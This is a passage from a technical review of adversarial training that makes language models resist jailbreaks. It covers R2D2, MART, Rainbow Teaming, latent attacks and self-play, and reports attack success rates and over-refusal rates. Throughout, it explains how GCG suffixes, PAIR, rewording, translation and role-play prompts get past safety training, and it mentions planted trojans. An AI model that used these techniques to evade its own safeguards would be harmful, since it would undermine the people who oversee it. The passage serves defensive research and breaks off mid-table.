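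Even a modest rate of wrongful refusals can be a serious problem, because most users aren't attackers. Jain and colleagues' filter caught almost every GCG suffix, but it also flagged an average of 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts, depending on the version. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter that flags 9% of ordinary prompts will refuse about 90 of them for every attack it stops.

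## What did the first attempts to train on discovered attacks show?

Between 2022 and 2024, five studies trained language models on attacks that people or programs had found. In four of them, this made the models much more resistant to the kind of attack used in training. Results on other kinds of attack were much less consistent, and attackers that searched again against the trained model still found failures.

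### A filter for violent stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to build a system that almost never fails. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce an injury to any character. A smaller model, a classifier with 304 million parameters, estimated the probability that the new sentence did so, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. The attackers targeted the classifier, and an injury that it let through counted as a failure.

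The original classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote stories that contained an injury but got a score below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' stories, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still accepted. This produced 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. If they clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. This produced 4,904 examples.

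The tool worked rather like GCG, with a person making sure the story still made sense and contained an injury. The researchers also tried to train a language model as the attacker, but failed.

After each round, they trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed one ordinary example for each attack they added, so any improvement had to come from the kind of data rather than the amount. They then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a failure:

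| Contractor's method | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

At these rates, a contractor using the tool for eight hours would find about 37 failures in the original classifier and 18 in the final one. The training made attacks take longer to find, but a determined attacker could still find them.

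Some of the improvement carried over to a new method of attack, since classifiers trained only on the unassisted stories and paraphrases also took longer to break with the tool than the original classifier did. Stories that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, so most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

Performance on ordinary stories did not change. In a random sample of 100,033 examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. This is good evidence that the training did no harm, but two misses are too few to reveal an improvement. Misses were rare partly because the threshold was so strict that the final system discarded any sentence with a score above 0.18%, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. A story generator can replace a discarded sentence with another, and people rated the filtered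 stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones.

Redwood Research later decided that its first public account of the project had been too positive. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% probability of containing an injury.

The team also found that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. With a threshold of 50% instead of 0.18%, it passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted stories kept out of training, although most contained injuries. The team suspected that it had learned to give slightly higher injury scores to text that looked like the contractors' work, without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere.

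Several choices may have contributed to this. Many contractors found a simple trick and reused it, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted stories. More frequent updates might have stopped the old tricks from working and forced the contractors to find new ones. Most of their stories also involved borderline injuries, so the training data had few examples of the worst failures. The team did not treat the project as strong evidence against adversarial training, because a larger model and better choices might have produced much better results.

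### Training on human prompts and testing with suffixes

In 2023, Jain and colleagues considered generating GCG suffixes during training but decided it would take too much computation. They estimated that attacks like GCG need 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images, and a single suffix could take hours to generate even with several GPUs.

The training data consisted of human red-teaming prompts that Ganguli and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. People had written these prompts to attack different models, and the set stayed fixed during training, so the attacks did not adapt to the model being trained. The test used GCG suffixes, which look nothing like the training prompts.

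The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on ordinary instructions. A fifth of the time, they used a harmful prompt instead and trained the model to reply with an apology. They had to mix the two because a model trained only on harmful prompts soon refused everything. In another version, they started with a model that could already follow instructions and trained it on the same mixture for 500 steps.

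| Training | Success of plain requests | Success with a suffix | Win rate on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
| Harmful prompts mixed in from the start | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
| Harmful prompts mixed in afterwards | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

The training made almost no difference to the suffix attack. However, the models hardly learned to refuse harmful requests even without a suffix. A suffix can add little when a model already complies 89% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that had learned to refuse human attacks would also resist suffixes.

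Jain and colleagues also tried lowering the probability of the harmful replies in the dataset and raising that of the apology. The resulting model answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When they used fewer harmful prompts, the model repeated a single token. They considered these models unusable and did not measure their robustness.

### Four rounds of attack and repair

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, used an attacker that changed along with the defender. Both began as copies of a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, and the researchers supplied about 1,700 harmful prompts written by people. Each round had four steps:

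1. The attacker read prompts from the previous round and wrote similar ones.
2. The defender answered them, and two scoring models rated each answer for safety and helpfulness.
3. The attacker trained on the new prompts that had drawn unsafe answers.
4. The defender trained on its own answers that had scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

The helpfulness score kept curt refusals out of the training data. In one example, the defender was asked what people who wanted to skip paying taxes would ask their accountant. It replied that not paying is illegal, then listed questions about legal ways to pay less. This answer qualified for training, but a safe, unhelpful refusal of a different prompt did not.

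The table shows the share of prompts that led to an unsafe answer, according to the safety scorer. The two sets of human prompts stayed the same throughout, while the attacker wrote new prompts in each round.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human prompts, same source as training | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Human prompts from Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
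| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Between rounds 1 and 2, the failure rate on both sets of human prompts fell by about a third, but the attacker's success rate rose slightly. Both the defender and the attacker were improving, and a developer who looked only at the human prompts would have missed the attacker's improvement.

The attacker's later decline is harder to interpret, because the defender may have become robust or the attacker may have stopped producing new kinds of attacks. The attacker learned by imitating successful prompts, and there were fewer of these as the defender improved. Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the attacks no longer produced enough training data. They thought further progress would need outside help, such as human red-teamers or another attack method.

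The same safety scorer was used to choose the training data and to evaluate the results. Its scores showed an 85% drop in failures on the first set of human prompts. When people judged the answers, the failure rate fell by a little over half, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The training made the model safer, but part of the improvement the scorer measured probably came from training the model to get good scores. By comparison, people found failures in 4.2% of the answers from Llama 2-Chat-70B, a Meta model that had gone through extensive human red-teaming.

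Between the first and last rounds, helpfulness scores fell by 3% to 4% on the researchers' own set of ordinary prompts and hardly changed on a public set.

Ge and colleagues also tried GCG as the attacker. Its suffixes drew the most harmful answers of any attack in the first round, but became much less effective once the defender had trained on them. This training improved the defender only modestly on human prompts. They suggest that the suffixes were easy to recognise because they were ungrammatical and always came at the end of the request. A defender could therefore learn to resist them without learning much about harmful requests in ordinary language.

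They left multi-turn conversations to future work. *MTSA* (2025) later used several rounds of red-teaming to train models for such conversations, with MART as one of its baselines.

### A stored pool of suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues found a cheaper way to use GCG during training. A search from scratch took them 20 minutes per suffix on a 7-billion-parameter model. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), instead keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests with suffixes and continues the earlier searches. Each training step goes as follows:

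1. Pick eight requests from the pool at random.
2. Improve each suffix with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the model on the eight attacked requests.

The program reset a fifth of the pool after every 50 updates to keep the suffixes varied. Training took 500 updates, or 16 hours on eight GPUs (128 GPU-hours). Finding a new suffix from scratch each time would have taken 4,000 searches and about 1,300 GPU-hours.

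This saves computation but makes the search shallower. Each suffix gets an average of about 11 GCG steps between resets, compared with 500 in a standard search. The method relies on the model changing slowly enough for an old suffix to remain a good starting point.

The update minimises the sum of three losses. If *a* is a request with its suffix and *t* is the agreeing opening that GCG is trying to produce, the first two are

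$$L_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid a)\big),\qquad L_{\text{toward}}=-\log p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid a)$$

The away loss makes the agreeing opening less likely, and the toward loss makes a fixed refusal more likely. The third loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, which preserves the model's general abilities.

The away loss is 2.3 when the agreeing opening has a probability of 90%, and only 0.01 when it has a probability of 1%. Once the opening is unlikely, making it even less likely barely reduces the loss. Under the method that ruined Jain and colleagues' models, a fall from one in a thousand to one in a million counted as much as a fall from certainty to one in a thousand. This difference may help explain why their models broke down and the R2D2 model did not.

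Mazeika and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral 7B with R2D2 and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base without training to refuse harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates over HarmBench's 400 text behaviours for these two models and for Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with several rounds of human red-teaming.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
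|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| GCG, used in R2D2's training | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Few-shot generation | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 cut GCG's success rate by more than nine-tenths. It worked about as well against AutoPrompt, which was not used in training but searches for suffixes in almost the same way. It helped much less against PAIR and TAP, which reword the request in fluent language. PAIR's success rate fell by less than a fifth and TAP's by less than a tenth.

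Even these reductions may not have come from the adversarial part of the training. Zephyr complied with two-thirds of the plain requests, so any training that taught it to refuse would probably have made several of the attacks less successful. A version of Mistral trained on refusals without suffixes would have been a better comparison.

A model's robustness to one attack is a poor guide to its robustness in general. GCG succeeded about six times as often on Llama 2 as on the R2D2 model, but PAIR succeeded only a fifth as often on Llama 2.

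The gap is even wider for the 200 standard behaviours, which leave out requests for copyrighted text and requests that come with a long context. On these, the R2D2 model complied with 1% of plain requests and none of the GCG attacks, but TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 83% against Zephyr. The training did little to restrict the model's outputs when an attacker reworded the request, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

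The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, while Mistral 7B Instruct, another chat model from the same base, scored 6.5. R2D2 may not be responsible for the whole difference, because the two models had different fine-tuning. The test can also miss over-refusal, a particular risk when a model is trained to give one fixed refusal.

### A varied collection of prompts

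In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) trained a model on readable attacks chosen for their variety. Their attacker uses MAP-Elites to fill a grid of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack with the best prompt for each combination. A language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to suit another, and the new prompt replaces the one already there if a judge decides that it drew a less safe reply.

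The researchers ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave them 1,500 prompts. A larger Llama 2 model wrote refusals for the prompts from 12 of the runs, and the researchers fine-tuned the target on these pairs. They kept the other 300 prompts for testing.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts from the other three runs | 92% | 0.3% |
| PAIR | 14% | 0% |
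| A new search against the current model | 92% | 39% |

The training looked almost perfect on the 300 test prompts, which were new to the model but came from the same attacker and had been optimised against the untrained model. When the researchers ran the search again on the trained model, the failure rate was 130 times as high as on those prompts. Even so, a fall from 92% to 39% is a substantial improvement, and the training had little effect on other abilities. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 22.4% to 21.9%, and its MMLU score fell from 41.2% to 40.5%.

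The fall in PAIR's success rate from 14% to zero after the training is encouraging because PAIR searches differently from Rainbow Teaming, though such a low starting rate left little room for improvement. Both methods write readable prompts, so the result doesn't show whether the training helps against suffix attacks.

Samvelyan and colleagues expected that alternating between attack and training would make the model more robust, but did not test this. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports the same experiment and again presents the benefit of further rounds only as an expectation. The five rounds in *Active Attacks* (2025) are a better test of the idea.

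### Transfer between kinds of attack

Each study left some attacks out of its tests, which limits what it can say about transfer:

| Study | Attacks used in training | Attacks missing from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Stories by people, paraphrases, tool-assisted rewrites | Fully automatic attackers |
| Jain and colleagues | Prompts by people | PAIR and similar searches |
| Ge and colleagues | Readable prompts from a trained attacker | PAIR and similar searches |
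| Mazeika and colleagues | GCG suffixes | Conversations of several turns |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Readable prompts in many styles | GCG and other suffix searches |

Training on suffixes seems to give little protection against readable attacks. The GCG experiment in MART and the R2D2 results both suggest this, although they came from different models and training methods.

Training on one kind of readable attack gives some protection against others. The evidence comes from the violent stories, the Anthropic prompts in MART, and PAIR's failure after Rainbow Teaming. But these tests were easier than the ones R2D2 faced. Only Mazeika and colleagues ran several strong attackers of a different kind directly against the trained model, and they found the weakest transfer. The other methods might have shown weaker transfer under the same tests.

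None of the five studies properly tested whether training on readable attacks protects against suffixes. The HarmBench results suggest that it might. Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat both come from the Llama 2 base model, but only the latter had extensive training on human red-teaming. PAIR succeeded 53.5% of the time on Vicuna and 9.3% on Llama 2 Chat, while GCG succeeded 65.5% and 32.5%. If the safety training caused these differences, it removed more than four-fifths of PAIR's successes and half of GCG's. This is weak evidence because the rest of the two models' fine-tuning also differs.

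Later developers continued to train on collections of attacks in the hope that the protection would generalise. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences in 2025, including three of this type. StruQ and MetaSecAlign mainly target prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers mainly targets jailbreaks. All three used attacks made with fixed rules and optimisation. Nasr and colleagues give an example of an attack that gets past StruQ, found by searching against the trained model.

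## Is it better to train on written attacks or on changes inside the model?

In the fullest comparison so far, training on both written attacks and changes inside the model gave the most robust models, though these also refused many harmless requests. Searching for written attacks is slow, but inside the network a prompt is a set of numbers that a program can adjust gradually, like the pixels of a picture. Researchers therefore also train models to behave well while a program disturbs their internal numbers. This is the closest method for language models to classical adversarial training.

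### One training step

A language model first turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attacked these lists directly. Suppose a pupil asks the homework tutor for the answers to exercise 5. Let E(x) be the embeddings of the request, ŷ an agreeing reply and y a refusal. The attacker looks for a change δ<sub>i</sub> to each token's embedding that makes agreement as likely as possible:

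$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

The budget ε limits the size of each change. In the experiments it was 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. The search takes ten steps of projected gradient ascent, as in the image attacks.

The program then keeps δ* fixed and updates the model to lower this loss:

$$L=-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*}\big)+\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*}\big)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

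As in R2D2, the first term makes the refusal more likely, the second makes agreement less likely, and the third preserves the model's ordinary abilities, here using a harmless question x<sub>u</sub> and its answer y<sub>u</sub>. If the attack raises the probability of agreement to 60% and leaves the probability of refusal at 5%, the first two terms are 3.0 and −0.5. The update makes the tutor more likely to refuse despite the disturbance.

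The second term can fall without limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues cut the losses off at set values. They also tried R2D2's version of this term, which levels off on its own, but couldn't get a model with it that was both robust and useful.

*Latent adversarial training* disturbs the model's activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical set-up. Each of its 500 rounds uses 16 gradient steps to disturb the embeddings and the activations at three deeper layers, then updates the model four times.

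### Why internal attacks are cheaper

R2D2 runs five GCG steps per attack and tests 512 swaps in each step, which takes about 2,570 passes through the network. An embedding attack needs 20 passes because it follows the gradient without testing swaps.

The real saving is smaller than this 128-fold difference suggests, because a GPU can run many passes at once. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. *MixAT* (2025) puts the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model at $192 with R2D2, $20 with embedding attacks and $8 with latent attacks.

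The search for attacks still takes up most of the computation in adversarial training. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight attack steps account for about two-thirds of it. They cut the total by 30% by searching on a smaller copy of the model and training far fewer parameters. This made the models somewhat less robust, and they tested the method only on classifiers.

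### Embedding attacks compared with R2D2

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether training on embedding attacks protects a model against written ones. PAIR succeeded against Zephyr 7B 10% of the time after embedding training and 40% of the time after R2D2. The embedding-trained model scored slightly lower on standard tests of knowledge, but it was much less likely to refuse harmless requests.

R2D2 partly taught its model to react to how a request was phrased. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". Harmful requests that began this way also got past it. The researchers saw some of this in their own models, and they blame training sets in which nearly every harmful request is a blunt command.

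They also ran a control that the R2D2 experiments lacked. When they trained the small model Gemma on the same data without attacking the embeddings, it became no more robust. So the gain came from the attacks and not just from extra training to refuse.

Training Gemma with a single large attack step worked about as well as training with ten, though it was slightly worse for utility. This is surprising because one-step training on images gave no protection against a stronger search. However, the image networks were tested against a stronger version of the attack used in training, while Gemma was tested against written attacks, which can't make the same fine adjustments.

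The evidence linking internal and written attacks is weaker than it looks, because it probably comes from only four models. Across versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG, which produces written attacks. The p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of this size would give with four models.

*MixAT* tested the same two Zephyr models and got the opposite result for PAIR, which succeeded 7.5% of the time on the R2D2 model and 42.5% on the embedding-trained one. Both papers used only 40 requests, but chance is unlikely to explain such large differences. The papers may have differed in how they ran PAIR or formatted the prompts. In a larger test, Mazeika and colleagues had found that PAIR succeeded 48% of the time on the R2D2 model. The evidence on which method resists PAIR better is therefore poor.

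### Attacks on deeper layers

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues wanted to fix failures that developers have not found. They argue that deeper layers represent concepts more compactly and abstractly than the input does, so a small disturbance there might set off a failure even if nobody knows which prompt would.

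They tested this with *trojans*, hidden triggers planted in models during training. They then trained the models on clean data under latent attacks, without using the triggers. For image classifiers, this removed trojans better than training under pixel attacks did. For Llama 2, it worked better than training under embedding attacks on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of either method made the trojans more entrenched.

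They also trained a classifier on Redwood Research's violent stories and tested it on stories that contractors had written to fool classifiers. Training on latent attacks did only about 1% better than training on embedding attacks, on a measure that combines robustness with ordinary accuracy. They did not train on written attacks for comparison or test any jailbreaks. They also found latent training less predictable, because the results depended on the choice of layer and there was no principled way to set the budget.

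Sheshadri and colleagues designed their latent attacks to produce a particular harmful reply, whereas those of Casper and colleagues only made the correct output less likely. Sheshadri's team started with Llama 2 7B Chat and compared several additions to ordinary refusal training. PAIR attacks succeeded 17.7% of the time on the original model, 6.5% after R2D2 and 3.0% after embedding training. GCG attacks succeeded 16.8%, 0.7% and 1.9% of the time, so R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, did slightly better against them. A model trained on both embedding and latent attacks matched or beat R2D2 on all but one of the paper's measures. However, the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their judge counted as successful had actually failed, so differences of one or two points mean little.

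Their Llama 3 experiment shows more clearly what the internal attacks add, because it includes refusal training alone:

| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks | 3.3% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone stopped most GCG attacks but didn't help against PAIR. Adding the internal attacks reduced both attacks' success rates by about three-quarters and lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.6 points. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The researchers were able to jailbreak it by hand, but found it fairly hard.

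### Short suffixes in training, long suffixes in tests

Another way to save computation is to keep training on text but use shorter attacks. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that resisting a suffix of M tokens requires training on suffixes whose length grows only with √M.

Their proof concerns a much simpler problem. A one-layer transformer sees N solved examples of a regression problem and has to predict the answer to a new one. The attacker adds M further examples at the end and alters their inputs, which stands in for adding a suffix to a prompt. If each input has d features, the error under attack is at most of order

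$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

If the test suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the length of the training suffix leaves the last term unchanged, because its numerator and denominator both grow 16-fold.

The proof makes several strong assumptions:

- The transformer's attention mechanism is linear, unlike that of ordinary language models.
- The data are Gaussian, and the attacker can move each added input only a limited distance.
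- The attacker wants any large error, whereas a jailbreaker wants a particular kind of reply.
- Training minimises an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss itself.
- The suffix is not much longer than the original prompt.

The result also leaves out constant factors, so it can't tell a developer how many tokens to use.

The experiments are better evidence about language models. Fu and colleagues trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the attacks' success rate by at least 30% in every test. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

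GCG's success rate also rose with the ratio √M<sub>test</sub>/M<sub>train</sub>, with a correlation above 0.7 for all five models. This doesn't confirm the square root, because a rate that rises with test length and falls with training length would correlate with many similar ratios. The correlation was weak or absent for some other suffix attacks, partly because training had already reduced their success rates to almost zero.

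Training on longer suffixes didn't protect against PAIR any better than training on short ones. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, and to 55% after training on 50-token ones.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ran embedding training on some of the same models, with a similar set of 100 test requests. Training took 6 to 16 minutes and cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 64% to 8%. The success rates before training differ between the studies partly because Fu and Wang averaged over five tries per prompt.

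However, the embedding-trained models gave much worse answers to ordinary questions. Fu and Wang measured how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. The rate fell from 77% to 37% for Vicuna and from 91% to 16% for Mistral-7B, while the models trained on suffixes stayed near or above 50%. Fu and Wang got Vicuna back to 65% by adding a loss term that evens out the embedding matrix, and PAIR then succeeded 16% of the time. In this rough comparison, embedding training was far faster and protected better against PAIR, but it did more harm to the models' ordinary answers.

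### Combining written and internal attacks

*MixAT* trained the same base models on written attacks, internal attacks and a mixture of the two. The written attacks reword a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. Half of the mixed training attacks the embeddings of a reworded request, and the other half attacks the embeddings of the original request.

The table shows the results for Zephyr 7B. "Any attack" is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one method succeeded, and the next column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

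| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Embedding attacks | 5% | 42.5% | 70% | 50.8% | $20 |
| Latent attacks | 45% | 85% | 97.5% | 93.2% | $8 |
| Paraphrases | 55% | 15% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| Paraphrases with embedding attacks | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% | $11 |
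| The same, with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

Training on embedding attacks protected the model mainly against suffixes, and training on paraphrases protected it mainly against other rewording. With either method alone, at least one attack still worked on more than two-thirds of the requests. Training on a mixture of the two reduced this to 15% and took about the same resources as training on paraphrases alone.

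The pattern was similar on larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, training on embedding attacks cut GCG's success rate from 70% to 12.5%, but PAIR still worked 65% of the time. Training on paraphrases alone gave almost no protection against either attack. Training on the mixture brought GCG down to 7.5% and PAIR to 2.5%.

Part of this robustness comes from refusing too much. After mixed training, Qwen2.5-32B answered only 47% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered about 40%. The training would therefore have to be much more selective to suit a general assistant. General tests would not have shown the problem, since Qwen2.5-32B's MMLU score fell by less than half a point.

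Training also protected the model better when the researchers kept generating new attacks as the model changed. At least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests with this method, compared with 52.5% when they generated all the training attacks against the original Llama 3 8B.

The latent-trained Zephyr in the table remained useful but gained little robustness. A second version resisted more attacks, but its MMLU score fell from 56% to 23%. The researchers used Sheshadri and colleagues' code but could not reproduce the published Llama 3 results either. Latent training therefore appears to need careful tuning.

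### Failures that nobody has written

Internal attacks can produce behaviour that no known prompt does. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, weakened planted backdoors without knowing their triggers. A red-teamer could find such a backdoor only by happening to write its trigger.

But training on changes inside the model can still miss some failures. If the internal attacker could produce every state that a written attack can, a model that resisted it would also resist text. An embedding attack falls far short of this, because it can't add words and a change of 5% to 10% is usually too small to turn one token into another. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that trained models can still fail when someone puts a request into the past tense or another language because the reworded request lies outside the small neighbourhood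 that training covered.

They address this by finding better starting points. They use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text before a given passage, to write prompts that would naturally lead to a harmful reply. They generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keep the 16 that work best, and train on embedding attacks that start from those prompts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, 2026) think the harmful replies in training also need more variety. Most latent attacks are designed to produce one fixed reply, usually plain agreement. Their attacker learns up to 512 disturbances at once and gets a higher reward when they push the model's later layers strongly in different directions. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average harmfulness scores (lower is safer) and the share of harmless but sensitive requests it refused.

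| Training | GCG | TAP | Translated requests | Requests encoded as programming tasks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 34.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 6.9 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | 4.0 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 15.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.3 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5% |

Earlier methods already helped a good deal with translated requests, which counts against part of Hu and colleagues' argument, but they hardly helped with encoded ones. In a separate test, the 64 most dissimilar disturbances worked as well as all 512, and both worked better than a single one, so variety seems to matter more than the number of attacks.

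Internal attacks can also create states that no possible input would produce, as Casper and colleagues note. Training against those states may make a model worse at ordinary tasks to prevent failures that could never happen. This might explain some of the lost utility, but nobody has separated this effect from the other effects of training.

Fu and Wang's theory shows how a model can be both robust and useless. They analyse a simple transformer like the one in the suffix-length proof and show that the bound on its error under attack falls as the embedding budget ε grows. But their formula for the trained model also implies that, if the embeddings stay fixed, a very large ε pushes every prediction towards zero. An attacker can't manipulate such a model because its predictions don't depend on its input, much like a chatbot that refuses every request.

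A developer also can't read an internal attack. Perez and colleagues could see from their written attacks that their chatbot handled questions about being invisible badly, but a successful δ is a table of numbers. A developer can't tell from it which prompts would cause the same failure, and can try it only on models whose activations they can change.

Developers can still read the model's replies when the attack is a change inside the model. Chen and colleagues found that some of their disturbances led to role-play, others to computer code or other languages, and that each had a similar effect across many requests. Developers can learn from this what kinds of bad reply the model can give, but they still have to search for text to find out what a user would have to type to get one.

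## Does it help to train attacker and defender together?

Training an attacker and a defender together makes the defender more robust. In one controlled comparison, though, the defender got more than four-fifths of the improvement from an attacker that rewrote requests but never learned to rewrite them better. Co-training uses attacks in ordinary text rather than changes inside the model.

### One round of co-training

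Suppose a developer co-trains the homework tutor with an attacker, much as Perez and colleagues proposed for their chatbot in 2022. One round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a goal, such as getting the answers to exercise 5.
2. The attacker writes several prompts for that goal.
3. The tutor replies to each prompt.
4. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the answers it gives away.
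5. The attacker's reward is this score, and the tutor's reward is 1 minus the score.
6. The program updates both models so that outputs with high rewards become more likely.

One common way to do the last step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same goal. If attempt *i* has reward r<sub>i</sub>, and the group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its *advantage* is

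$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the attacker's four prompts score 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. Their advantages are about −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6, so the update makes the fourth prompt more likely and the first two less likely. The defender's advantages are the same numbers with the signs reversed, so it becomes less likely to give its fourth reply again. If all four prompts fail completely, every reward is the same and neither model learns anything from them, so training against a very weak attacker improves the defender little.

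The developer also includes harmless goals, such as getting a hint, so that refusing everything doesn't earn the full reward.

### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues built Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The model receives different instructions for each role, and before each move it writes out reasoning that the other role doesn't see. The attacker rewrites half of the starting requests, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. Some of the requests it rewrites are harmless, and it tries to make these look harmful.

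A classifier called WildGuard judges whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains or loses points for the harmfulness of its reply and again for whether it was right to refuse. If each part is worth one point, the main outcomes are:

| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
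| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Both roles also earn a reward for using the right format, and the attacker earns another for not changing whether a request is harmful.

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Their main baseline used the same reinforcement learning but trained only the defender, on a fixed set of prompts. In both cases, they also used ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers to harmless requests, which preserved its conversational ability.

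They report that self-play made models 17.33% safer than this baseline. The figure is for Qwen2.5-14B and matches the average relative change across 11 tests, nine with harmful requests and two with harmless ones. More than half of it comes from one test of plain harmful requests, where a drop in the failure rate from 0.3% to zero counts as a 100% improvement. Without that test, the average is 9%. The same calculation over all 11 tests gives about 9%, 1%, −1% and 14% for the other four models.

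The separate results for Qwen2.5-14B are more informative. WildJailbreak is a collection of requests in plain and disguised versions, and DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a set of prompts that tell a model to act as a character without rules.

| Test | Original | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
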